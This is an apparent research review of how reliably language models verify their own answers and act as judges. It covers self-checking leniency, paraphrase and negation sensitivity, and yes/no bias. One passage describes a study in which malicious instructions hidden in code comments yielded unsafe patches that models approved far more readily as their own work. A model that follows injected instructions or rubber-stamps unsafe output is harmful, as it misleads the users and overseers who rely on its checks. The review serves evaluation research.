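The pattern may arise partly because verifier gain shrinks as the generator improves. A strong model makes few mistakes that self-checking could remove, while most of the other models it checks are weaker and make more. Its self-checks would therefore show smaller gains even if it judged its own work as well as anyone else's.

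Strong models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers than weaker models do. Having fewer wrong answers to catch can't explain this, because the share doesn't depend on how many there are. But the mistakes a strong model still makes may be harder to spot.

Similarity between models seems to matter too. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This suggests that similar models miss the same errors, so a model may be especially likely to miss its own.

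A different model may therefore catch what the first one missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

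### From failed corrections to built-in checking

More direct evidence suggests that a word like "wait" can trigger a real check. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from an outside source. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. Adding "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

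The models could therefore recognise many of these errors but did not check for them. However, the test concerns whether a model corrects itself as it continues writing, and the models were not asked to judge a finished answer.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues made the early and influential claim that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. As Song recounts, they found that models became less accurate when asked to correct themselves without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues later attributed the problem more to models' difficulty detecting errors than to their ability to fix them.

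Researchers then began training models to correct themselves, including by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* reports improvements from several of these methods, but also notes work in which repeated revision made the output worse. Newer reasoning models often check and revise as they go, as the Qwen3 figures suggest. So the 2023 claim is out of date as a general statement about reasoning. It still holds up fairly well for a separate check after the model has finished, since Lu and colleagues found that such a check brought almost no gain in the models that already check their work the most.

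### Making the same mistake twice

The clearest evidence that models are lenient toward their own errors comes from a study of medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all verdicts were wrong.

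The published averages imply that the models also accepted most of their right answers, rejecting between 12% and 20% of them depending on the dataset. Together, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers give a d' of roughly 0.4, compared with 1.28 in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, so the models were both lenient and poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

To test whether the models were especially lenient toward their own mistakes, the researchers had each of the six judge wrong answers from all six. The prompt was always the same and didn't say which model had written the answer. The analysis adjusted for some verifiers accepting more answers in general and some generators making more convincing mistakes. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had written it.

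Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If a model accepts 60% of another model's errors, its odds of accepting one are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 raises the acceptance rate to about 78%, and multiplying them by 8.5 raises it to about 93%.

This effect may arise because the model misreads the image in the same way when it solves the problem and when it checks the answer. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, its new answer matched or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time. This explanation is more likely than a bias toward its own answers, which would require the model to recognise them without being told.

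The researchers swapped each image for a similar one and repeated the check. The models still accepted about 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. The image affected some verdicts, but hardly more for right answers than for wrong ones, so paying more attention to it would not by itself help the models tell them apart. Jin and colleagues propose a fix that tests one specific visual detail instead.

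Most errors persisted when the researchers fed the verdicts back to the model. Over five rounds, the model answered, checked its answer, and used the verdict and explanation to try again. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the model still accepted them as correct. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

These small models averaged only 41% accuracy on the task. In a separate comparison, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The 71% figure is therefore a poor guide to self-checks in other fields, but the comparison between a model's own errors and those of others is informative.

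### Stronger models checking their own proofs

*Hard2Verify* reports more favourable results. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent mathematics competition problems, and human experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. The three models then judged the steps in their own and each other's solutions.

All three models usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. A verifier that accepted every step would only match the share written correctly, so to beat it a model has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. But when most steps in a solution are wrong, a verifier that rejected every step would also pass this test.

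GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps but 85% of GPT-5's. Gemini also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions.

That could be the same leniency that Jin and colleagues measured, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, catching a smaller share of them than of its own. Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to spot. With only three models, a model's leniency toward its own errors is hard to separate from differences in how subtle the errors are.

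GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are from 2025, and models much stronger at mathematics have appeared since. These newer models may be better at checking proofs, but their remaining errors may be harder to find, so these results don't show whether self-checks have become more useful.

### When a self-check rejects good work

Self-checks do harm by rejecting right answers as well as by accepting wrong ones. In the five-round experiment on medical images, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Some wrong answers became right, so a larger number of right answers must have become wrong.

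The risk of rejecting a correct answer can also grow with the answer's length. Gemini rejected about 7% of the correct steps it had written, and the solutions in *Hard2Verify* averaged about nine steps. If one rejected step fails the whole proof and the mistakes are independent, Gemini would reject roughly half of its own correct nine-step proofs. In practice the mistakes probably cluster in certain proofs. Gemini's balanced accuracy on whole solutions from all three models was 86%, so it rejected at most 29% of the correct ones.

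In an earlier experiment that Song describes, a second round of review by the same model raised the number of false alarms by 62% without finding more real errors.

Models also give up right answers when shown an argument for a wrong one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options in a multiple-choice test. Each model then answered the same questions in a fresh conversation. When it was right, the researchers showed it one of its own arguments for a wrong option, without saying who wrote it, and asked again. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23% of its right answers, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97%.

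Many self-checks have the model write a critique before its verdict, and a critique that argues convincingly for the wrong conclusion could have a similar effect. The models here weren't doing a yes-or-no self-check, though, and they had to answer without extended reasoning.

### Does it matter whether the answer is presented as the model's own?

A researcher can tell a model in the prompt that it wrote an answer, or can place the answer in the conversation as something the model has just said. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods in ten models, presenting the same code or other action each way.

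Placing work in the model's own turn of the conversation affected its ratings much more than stating that the model was the author, which had little effect by itself. Models often rated work in their own turn as safer or more correct than the same work in a user's message in a fresh conversation. In one test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in code comments and kept the unsafe patches (proposed code changes) that resulted. The models were five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own earlier work.

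The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the work itself. It was much weaker, or absent, when another model or a person had produced the work and the researchers only made it look like the model's own. Developers who test a self-check on a fixed set of other people's answers may therefore miss the problem.

The bias also made it harder to tell correct code patches from incorrect ones, because it raised the ratings of incorrect patches more. The AUROC was 0.99 with the neutral presentation, but fell to 0.92 when the model gave the rating in its next turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

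It isn't clear how much of this drop comes from the presentation alone. The text of *Self-Attribution Bias* gives 0.99 as GPT-5's result under the neutral presentation, but a figure caption describes a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches. If the 0.99 came from Claude, the difference between the two models could account for some of the drop.

Other experiments found that telling a model who wrote a statement has a small or variable effect. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) told models, sometimes falsely, that they had written the statements they were judging. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more with statements it was told were its own. The experiment measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse at finding errors.

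Nikeghbal and colleagues found a larger effect, but they told the model that it had written the argument against its answer. This made all seven models more likely to abandon a right answer, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which already abandoned right answers almost every time, to 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

The researchers told each model that it had produced the argument in an earlier session when asked the same question. This gave the model a sensible reason to reconsider, because it implied that the model had once reached a different conclusion. In fact, the researchers had instructed it to argue for the wrong option.

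Putting the check in a fresh conversation doesn't always help. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for errors planted in work it had written. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, was 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work and 28.6% in a new one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the reviewer in the new conversation also didn't see the original request.

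This result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Khullar and colleagues, because the model hadn't made the planted errors by itself. A fresh conversation is still a sensible precaution where leniency would be harmful. But Jin and colleagues tested models in fresh conversations, without telling them who had written the answer, and the models still favoured their own mistakes.

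## How often does rewording the same question change the verdict?

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, compiled pairs of instructions like these two:

```
Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only.
Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO.
```

The second prompt is a paraphrase of the first because the judgement, its direction and the two permitted answers are the same. Yet across 24 judges, pairs like this one produced different verdicts on about 6 more statements in every 100 than sending the same prompt twice did. This difference ranged from about 1 to 14 between judges.

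### Separating wording from noise

A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so a test of wording needs a baseline. That baseline is repeat agreement, which is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it gets the same prompt twice. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 10 of 100 statements after a rewording, but also on 8 of 100 when the prompt is simply repeated. The rewording then accounts for only about 2 of the 10 changes.

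Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much verdicts vary when a model repeats the same comparison. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its majority verdict for that pair. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, which may have caused some of the differences.

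Those runs were at temperature one. At temperature zero, the share of minority verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan thinks the remaining noise comes from the provider's servers, which don't do the arithmetic identically every time.

In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) found much less noise. They sent three judges the same prompts five times at temperature zero, and the verdicts stayed consistent, although the explanations varied. Noise evidently depends on the judge and the task, so a study of wording has to measure it for each combination.

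### What JudgeSense found

Bellibatlu and colleagues took 880 items from collections that people had already labelled, and wrote five instructions for each of four tasks. Each item comes with two of the five. The judge answers both prompts, then answers both again unchanged. The score compares the two kinds of agreement:

```
score = paraphrase agreement − repeat agreement
```

A negative score means that rewording reduces agreement by more than the judge's own noise does. The researchers tested 25 judges from eight companies, all at temperature zero except Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't accept that setting. The judges assessed text from people and other models, so the study tested judging in general rather than self-checks. The table shows the average loss of agreement (the score without its minus sign) among judges whose repeated verdicts agreed often enough for the score to be interpretable.

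| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Judges | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 0.181 |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct, YES or NO | 250 | 24 | 0.057 |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better, A or B | 130 | 20 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | Which of two passages is more relevant to a query, A or B | 250 | 24 | 0.034 |

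Factuality is the closest of the four to a self-check. The judges differed widely on it, as these five show.

| Judge | Agreement, same prompt twice | Agreement, two wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.990 | 0.960 | 0.030 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.114 |
| Magistral Small | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.140 |

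The score doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right, so a judge that always said YES would not be penalized, though no judge in the study came close to doing that. The score also can't show whether a rewording moved the criterion or changed discrimination. It can't show which wording is best either, because each item appeared with only one pair of wordings.

### Eight companies, not 25 independent judges

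Alibaba trained seven of the 25 judges. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so a weakness in one may well appear in the others. Treating them as independent would make the averages look more certain than they are, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by company when they calculated the uncertainty in those averages.

The researchers also tested whether the average loss exceeded 0.02, the smallest loss they considered important in practice. They chose a threshold above zero because if a rewording shifts a judge's replies even slightly, the true loss is above zero, and a large enough study would always detect it.

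Coherence and factuality passed this test. Preference narrowly failed after a correction for running four tests at once, and relevance failed clearly. All four had passed when the researchers treated the judges as independent. The researchers chose the somewhat arbitrary limit of 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results. With a limit of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

Despite the two failures, rewording may still do harm on the preference and relevance tasks, because the data for 13 of the 20 preference judges and 13 of the 24 relevance judges were too sparse to reliably detect a loss as small as the one observed.

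### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting the noise has a side effect. Suppose a judge says YES to a statement with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Its chance of giving the same verdict under both wordings is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Its chance of repeating itself on an identical prompt, averaged over the two wordings, is 1 − p − q + p² + q². Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

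```
score = −(p − q)²
```

Squaring shrinks small shifts. Suppose a rewording lowers two judges' probability of saying YES by 20 percentage points on average. The first judge has no noise, so it switches completely from YES to NO on a fifth of the statements and loses 0.20. The second is unsure about every statement and goes from 60% to 40% on each, so it loses only 0.04.

One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly and 62.8% of the time when it was reworded. Rewording lowered agreement by only 0.002, but the ratings were already unstable, with more than a third changing even when the prompt stayed the same.

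Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any result with repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of 98 results. Excluding them increases the largest loss, on coherence, which would otherwise be 0.158, and slightly reduces the loss on relevance, from 0.039 to 0.034. None of the overall conclusions depend on this exclusion.

The software around a model can also add noise. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 again through an agent harness, a program that manages a model's work on longer tasks, and sent the items in batches of fifty. On factuality, its repeat agreement fell from 1.000 to 0.910 and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.956 to 0.900. The loss, which is the difference between the two, shrank from 0.044 to 0.010 even though the model had become less consistent on both measures. A developer should therefore test a check in the software that will run it, and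 look at repeat agreement before the loss.

### Five possible ratings or two

Rewording the question reduced agreement about three times as much for coherence as for factuality, but judges had five possible answers for coherence and only two for factuality. With five answers, a small shift in judgment can change a rating from 3 to 4. To test whether this contributed to the gap, Bellibatlu and colleagues regrouped the same ratings, counting 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low. The loss of agreement on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

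So the width of the scale explains nearly three fifths of the loss on coherence, though this share depends on where the dividing line is drawn. Most disagreements on the original scale were also by a single point.

The result also suggests caution about yes-or-no checks, because a small loss on a yes-or-no task may hide larger changes in the model's confidence. If a rewording lowers a judge's confidence but leaves it just above the cutoff, the verdict is still YES and the test records perfect agreement.

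### Why the first version was withdrawn

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults in it. Its 75 items were described as coming from existing benchmarks but were written directly into the program. In every choice between two candidates, the correct one came first, so a judge that always replied "A" looked perfect. One of the factuality instructions also reversed the question, so "YES" meant opposite things under the two wordings, and a judge that answered both correctly was counted as disagreeing with itself.

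In the earlier version, the researchers used only three judges, all from one company, and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, they found that the two mattered about equally, and they retracted the claim.

Their first rebuilds also had faults. In one, some pairs of wordings appeared only with true statements and others only with false ones, so a judge that always gave the same answer would have seemed to react to the wording. The researchers found such faults by checking how well a program with no understanding could score.

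The assumption that paired instructions ask for the same judgement is largely untested. An automatic audit confirms that they permit the same answers and ask in the same direction, but no independent person or model has checked the assumption for all forty pairs. A judge might reasonably treat "accurate" as a stricter standard than "factually correct".

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines "the same question" more narrowly. It tests judges with typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and treats a fully reworded sentence as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. By that standard, JudgeSense compares different instruments. Under either definition, results from one wording need checking before anyone relies on them for another.

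### Five changed majorities out of twenty

Yagubyan compared majority verdicts instead of single ones. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged each of ten pairs of responses 20 times with each of two prompts. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge" and the other "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator". The majority verdict changed between prompts on two of the ten pairs for GPT-4o-mini and three of the ten for GPT-4.1-mini.

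With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50% even if the cases were independent, and they aren't, because both judges saw the same ten pairs. Yagubyan also chose responses of similar quality, which makes the verdict more likely to change than if one response were clearly better.

The second prompt added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a paraphrase. Some of the five changes may also be noise. A majority of 20 runs is much steadier than a single run, but Yagubyan estimates that it still differs from the majority of 50 runs about 3% of the time. That rate would be higher on close comparisons. The study is good evidence that a new prompt can change a verdict even after averaging, but it doesn't reliably show how often a paraphrase does.

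GPT-4o-mini had written one of the two responses in each pair, so when it was the judge, the test partly resembled a self-check. But it had to choose between the two responses rather than say whether its own was correct.

### Is the problem in the model or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. One common method scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the option labels. This can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in another form, and a new prompt can change the form the model uses.

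One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each reply and compared it with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

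The results on mathematics questions support their argument. For these questions, the rigid method already recognised equivalent ways of writing an answer, and accuracy varied little between templates with either method.

Accuracy can stay steady even when individual answers change, because some become right while others become wrong. Hua and colleagues also had people mark replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the replies were either all right or all wrong. The researchers considered this high agreement, but whether the reply was right depended on the template for the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that figure was 48%.

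Those percentages aren't comparable with the losses in JudgeSense, because a verdict has more chances to change across twelve templates than across two, and some of the twelve also changed the option labels or the reply format. The percentages still matter for self-checks, where the user depends on the verdict about one particular answer.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that using a model to score answers only raises the same question about how wording affects the judge. Hua and colleagues varied the prompts for the models that answered but kept the judge's prompt nearly fixed, so they couldn't measure how much the judge's verdicts depend on wording. They also gave the judge the correct answer, which a model checking its own answer doesn't have.

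Rigid scoring can affect JudgeSense too, because when its software can't read a reply, it counts that reply as a disagreement. On relevance, one wording drew nearly three times as many unreadable replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the other did, so the researchers don't treat that result as evidence about wording. On factuality, 17 of the 25 judges gave no unreadable replies, including the five judges with the largest losses. Rigid scoring therefore can't explain the main result for yes-or-no questions.

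### Are larger or newer models more stable?

Larger models aren't consistently more stable. The fairest comparison in JudgeSense is between three Qwen3 models of the same generation, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On factuality, they lost 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 respectively. On relevance, they lost 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036. Size did seem to reduce noise. Two of the smallest model's four results were too noisy to interpret, as were one of the middle model's and none of the largest's.

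In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested how steadily 11 models rated their confidence in their own answers. Larger models tended to be slightly steadier, but this improvement was often inconsistent between models and between ways of measuring confidence.

The evidence on newer models is weaker still. Of the sixteen JudgeSense judges with interpretable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash was near the bottom. But Llama 4 Scout was the least stable, below the older Llama 3.1 8B, which was also near the bottom. These models differ in size, maker and training as well as age. JudgeSense also dropped three flagship models because of their cost, so it provides little evidence about the most capable models.

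Hua and colleagues doubt that older models were very sensitive to wording in the first place. They tested two, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the first Mistral-7B-Instruct, and found the same pattern as in recent models. For the Llama model, the standard deviation across templates was 14 points with rigid scoring and under 2 when a model scored the answers. However, these tests covered how models answer questions, not how they judge answers.

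### Do these results apply to self-checks?

There is little direct evidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer trivia questions, then state how likely each answer was to be right. They then reworded the confidence question and asked it again about the same answers. If a system accepted only answers rated at least 0.8, the rewording would have changed the verdict on 9 of DeepSeek's 99 answers and 4 of Claude's.

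These rates are similar to the losses in JudgeSense, but they include random variation, which the study didn't measure by repeating the same wording. Claude ran at its default temperature, which the researchers couldn't change. The paraphrase also asked for a number from 0 to 100, so it may have changed the scale as well as the wording.

The study is too small to show whether the new wording made the checks better or worse. The AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.944 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.959 to 0.927 for Claude. Each model had made fewer than ten mistakes, so a few answers could account for either change.

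*Look It Up* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. On 100 questions, the models' confidence scores under two wordings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But the verdicts could still change, because a wording that lowered every score equally would leave the correlation just as high. Phalod compared two opening sentences for a self-check and presents the results as evidence of sensitivity to wording, not as a survey of all possible prompts.

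Xia and colleagues instead reworded the instruction to answer the question. They tried ten versions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and looked at cases where the answer kept its meaning. The standard deviation of P(True) averaged 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.07 on another. Confidence that the models stated in words or numbers varied by only 0.01 to 0.02.

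Stated confidence was steadier than P(True) under rewording partly because it was less sensitive to changes in general. It also changed much less when the models gave answers with different meanings. A self-check that barely reacts to the answer will be stable under rewording, so a developer who chooses a prompt for its stability should also check that it separates right answers from wrong ones.

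The JudgeSense figure for factuality could be too high or too low for a self-check. Rewording flips a verdict most easily when the evidence is close to the cutoff. Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models typically gave their own answers a P(True) near 50%, so those verdicts should flip easily. A post-trained model that confidently accepts its own mistakes would change few verdicts, but many of the unchanged verdicts would be wrong.

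Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, report results closer to the second case. They gave five small open models ready-made answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models' confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it tended to be higher for wrong answers that the models had produced themselves.

When a model checks its own answer, the prompt can call it "your answer" or "the answer", a difference that tests on other people's text can't cover. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the two wordings, but it also changes where the answer appears. With "your answer", it is in the model's own turn of the conversation, and with "the answer", the user supplies it. Results from Khullar and colleagues suggest that this placement matters more than the wording.

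## What happens when the question is reversed or leads toward an answer?

Unlike a paraphrase, a reversed question should flip the verifier's answer while leaving its judgement the same: if it answers yes to "is this correct?", it should answer no to "is this incorrect?". The reversed prompt for the peach question looks like this.

```
Question: What U.S. state produces the most peaches?
Proposed answer: California produces the most peaches of any U.S. state.
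Is the proposed answer incorrect? Answer only "Yes" or "No".
Answer:
```

"No" now accepts the answer and "Yes" rejects it. A model that gets both prompts can give four combinations of replies.

| "Is it correct?" | "Is it incorrect?" | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accepts both times |
| No | Yes | Rejects both times |
| Yes | Yes | Accepts, then rejects |
| No | No | Rejects, then accepts |

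A verifier that often says yes to both "is it correct?" and "is it incorrect?" is biased toward yes. This bias lowers its criterion for accepting an answer when it is asked the first question and raises it when it is asked the second. Asking only one question can't reveal the bias, because a verifier may also often say yes to "is it correct?" when most of the answers are right.

People also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect in surveys.

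Exactly one verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong, so a judge that contradicts itself on 20% of answers is wrong at least 10% of the time, averaged over the two questions. Consistent verdicts can still both be wrong. However, replying "no" to both questions can be reasonable if an answer is partly right.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges both questions on four tasks: deciding whether an answer is truthful, whether a reply gives usable help with a prohibited goal, whether a text is toxic, and whether a sentence is grammatical. The judges reasoned in writing before they answered.

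The truthfulness task is the closest to a self-check, but it still tests judging in general because the judges hadn't written the answers. The researchers turned the answer options of TruthfulQA into 1,000 separate items and asked the judges both whether each answer was truthful and whether it was not truthful. The table shows how often each judge contradicted itself. The last column shows its lean across all four tasks in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning a lean toward yes.

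| Judge | Truthfulness | Average of four tasks | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| o4-mini | 8.6% | 7.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.5% | 8.2% | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 8.0% | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
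| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3% | 16.7% | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.0% | 47.7% | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 59.5% | −18.2 |

All four Llama models leaned toward yes and all four OpenAI models toward no, while the Qwen models were split. The leans were small except in Qwen 2.5 3B. After subtracting each judge's general lean, Hwang and colleagues found that judges leaned toward no on truthfulness questions and toward yes on grammar questions.

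For the strongest judges, reversing the question may reduce consistency little more than rewording it does. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.6% of the truthfulness items, including ordinary noise. In JudgeSense, rewording the question without reversing it lowered the average judge's agreement on factual statements by about 6 points after subtracting noise. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and statements.

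### A lean toward one word, or trouble with negation?

A model may also contradict itself because it misses the "not" or "in-" in the reversed question. It then treats both questions as the same, replying yes to both if it judges the answer right and no to both if it judges the answer wrong. A model biased toward yes replies yes to both in either case.

On a balanced set of answers, a model that misses the negation should contradict itself often but lean little toward yes or no, because its yes–yes and no–no pairs roughly cancel. Llama 3.2 1B fits this pattern, with contradictions on 66% of items and a lean of only 0.2 points. A model that was guessing would contradict itself about half the time, but Llama 3.2 1B did so 92% of the time on the grammar task. Qwen 2.5 3B seems more likely to have a true lean toward no. The evidence isn't conclusive for either model, because the lean is an average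 over four tasks and opposite leans on different tasks would also cancel. Counting yes–yes and no–no pairs separately for right and wrong answers would be a better test.

Other work also suggests that negation causes trouble. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models whether terms covered particular scenarios, using nine versions of the question. Adding a negation to a question about agreement shifted the share of "covered" judgements by 44 percentage points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and by 46 in its post-trained version. Post-training did not appear to fix this, though a shift in one direction could also come from a tendency to favour a particular word. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) had already tested negation separately from changes in answer labels and option order.

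Reversed questions can cause difficulty even without the word "not". Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, compared four kinds of change to yes-or-no questions and found many models particularly prone to inconsistent answers when a word was replaced with its antonym. Writing "incorrect" instead of "not correct" is therefore not enough to make a reversed question reliable. Antonyms can also leave a middle ground. A text may be neither good nor bad, so a model can consistently answer "no" when asked whether it is good and whether it is bad.

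### Why studies report opposite leans

Braun reports that models favor the word "no" in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The Llama models in the table above favor "yes", but much of this apparent conflict comes from how the studies measured the preference.

Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid, and asked for one-word replies. A neutral version offered both options ("Valid" or "Void"). Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". In English, the plain yes-or-no version produced 31% to 203% more "no" replies than the neutral version produced second-option replies. Four of the five models also gave more "no" replies to the "disagree" version than second-option replies to the neutral one, even though "no" then meant that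 the clause was valid. Braun concluded that they favoured the word "no" itself.

The second comparison should instead use the number of "Valid" answers to the neutral version as its baseline, because answering "no" to the "disagree" version also means the clause is valid. A consistent model would give these two answers equally often. In 3,394 English questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Valid", the first option, 2,915 times in the neutral version, but said "no" to the "disagree" version only 1,390 times. All five models said "no" less often than a consistent model would have.

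Braun's published counts allow a comparison that doesn't need the neutral question. If a model doesn't favor yes or no, exactly half of its replies to the "agree" and "disagree" versions combined will be yes. The actual shares were as follows.

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
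| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned toward yes in English, and GPT-4o barely leaned. Hwang and colleagues tested three of the same models and found leans in the same directions, with both Llama models leaning toward yes and GPT-4o very slightly toward no. The leans in Braun's data are much larger, perhaps because those models had to answer in one word, while the others reasoned first.

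The table also shows that the lean differs by language, but the German and Polish results come from one task each and the English results from seven, so the task may matter as much as the language.

A second pattern in Braun's English data needs another explanation. The models chose the first option less often in every yes-or-no version than in the neutral question, whether rejecting it meant answering "yes" or "no". They may have become more reluctant to endorse a claim, or the neutral question may have favoured that option because it always came first. Braun's design can't separate these possibilities.

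A model's bias toward yes or no can also reverse with the subject of the question. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova asked 16 small open models from four families simple questions, half with the correct answer yes and half no. Without examples in the prompt, all four families leaned toward yes on questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, but three leaned toward no on questions about a short described situation, such as whether one person was helping another. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the result suggests that testing a model on one kind of question is not enough to label it a "yes-sayer".

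### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows why even a balanced pair of questions can mislead. A model could favour "yes" because of the word itself, because it usually comes first in the list of permitted answers, or because it affirms what the question proposes.

Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to save others. The models were run in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 1,353,104 trials. The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the study measures how the form of a question changes a judgement, but not whether the judgement gets better or worse.

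Huang first reversed the question, asking the model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed the action. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the action when "no" means endorsing it.

```
stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1
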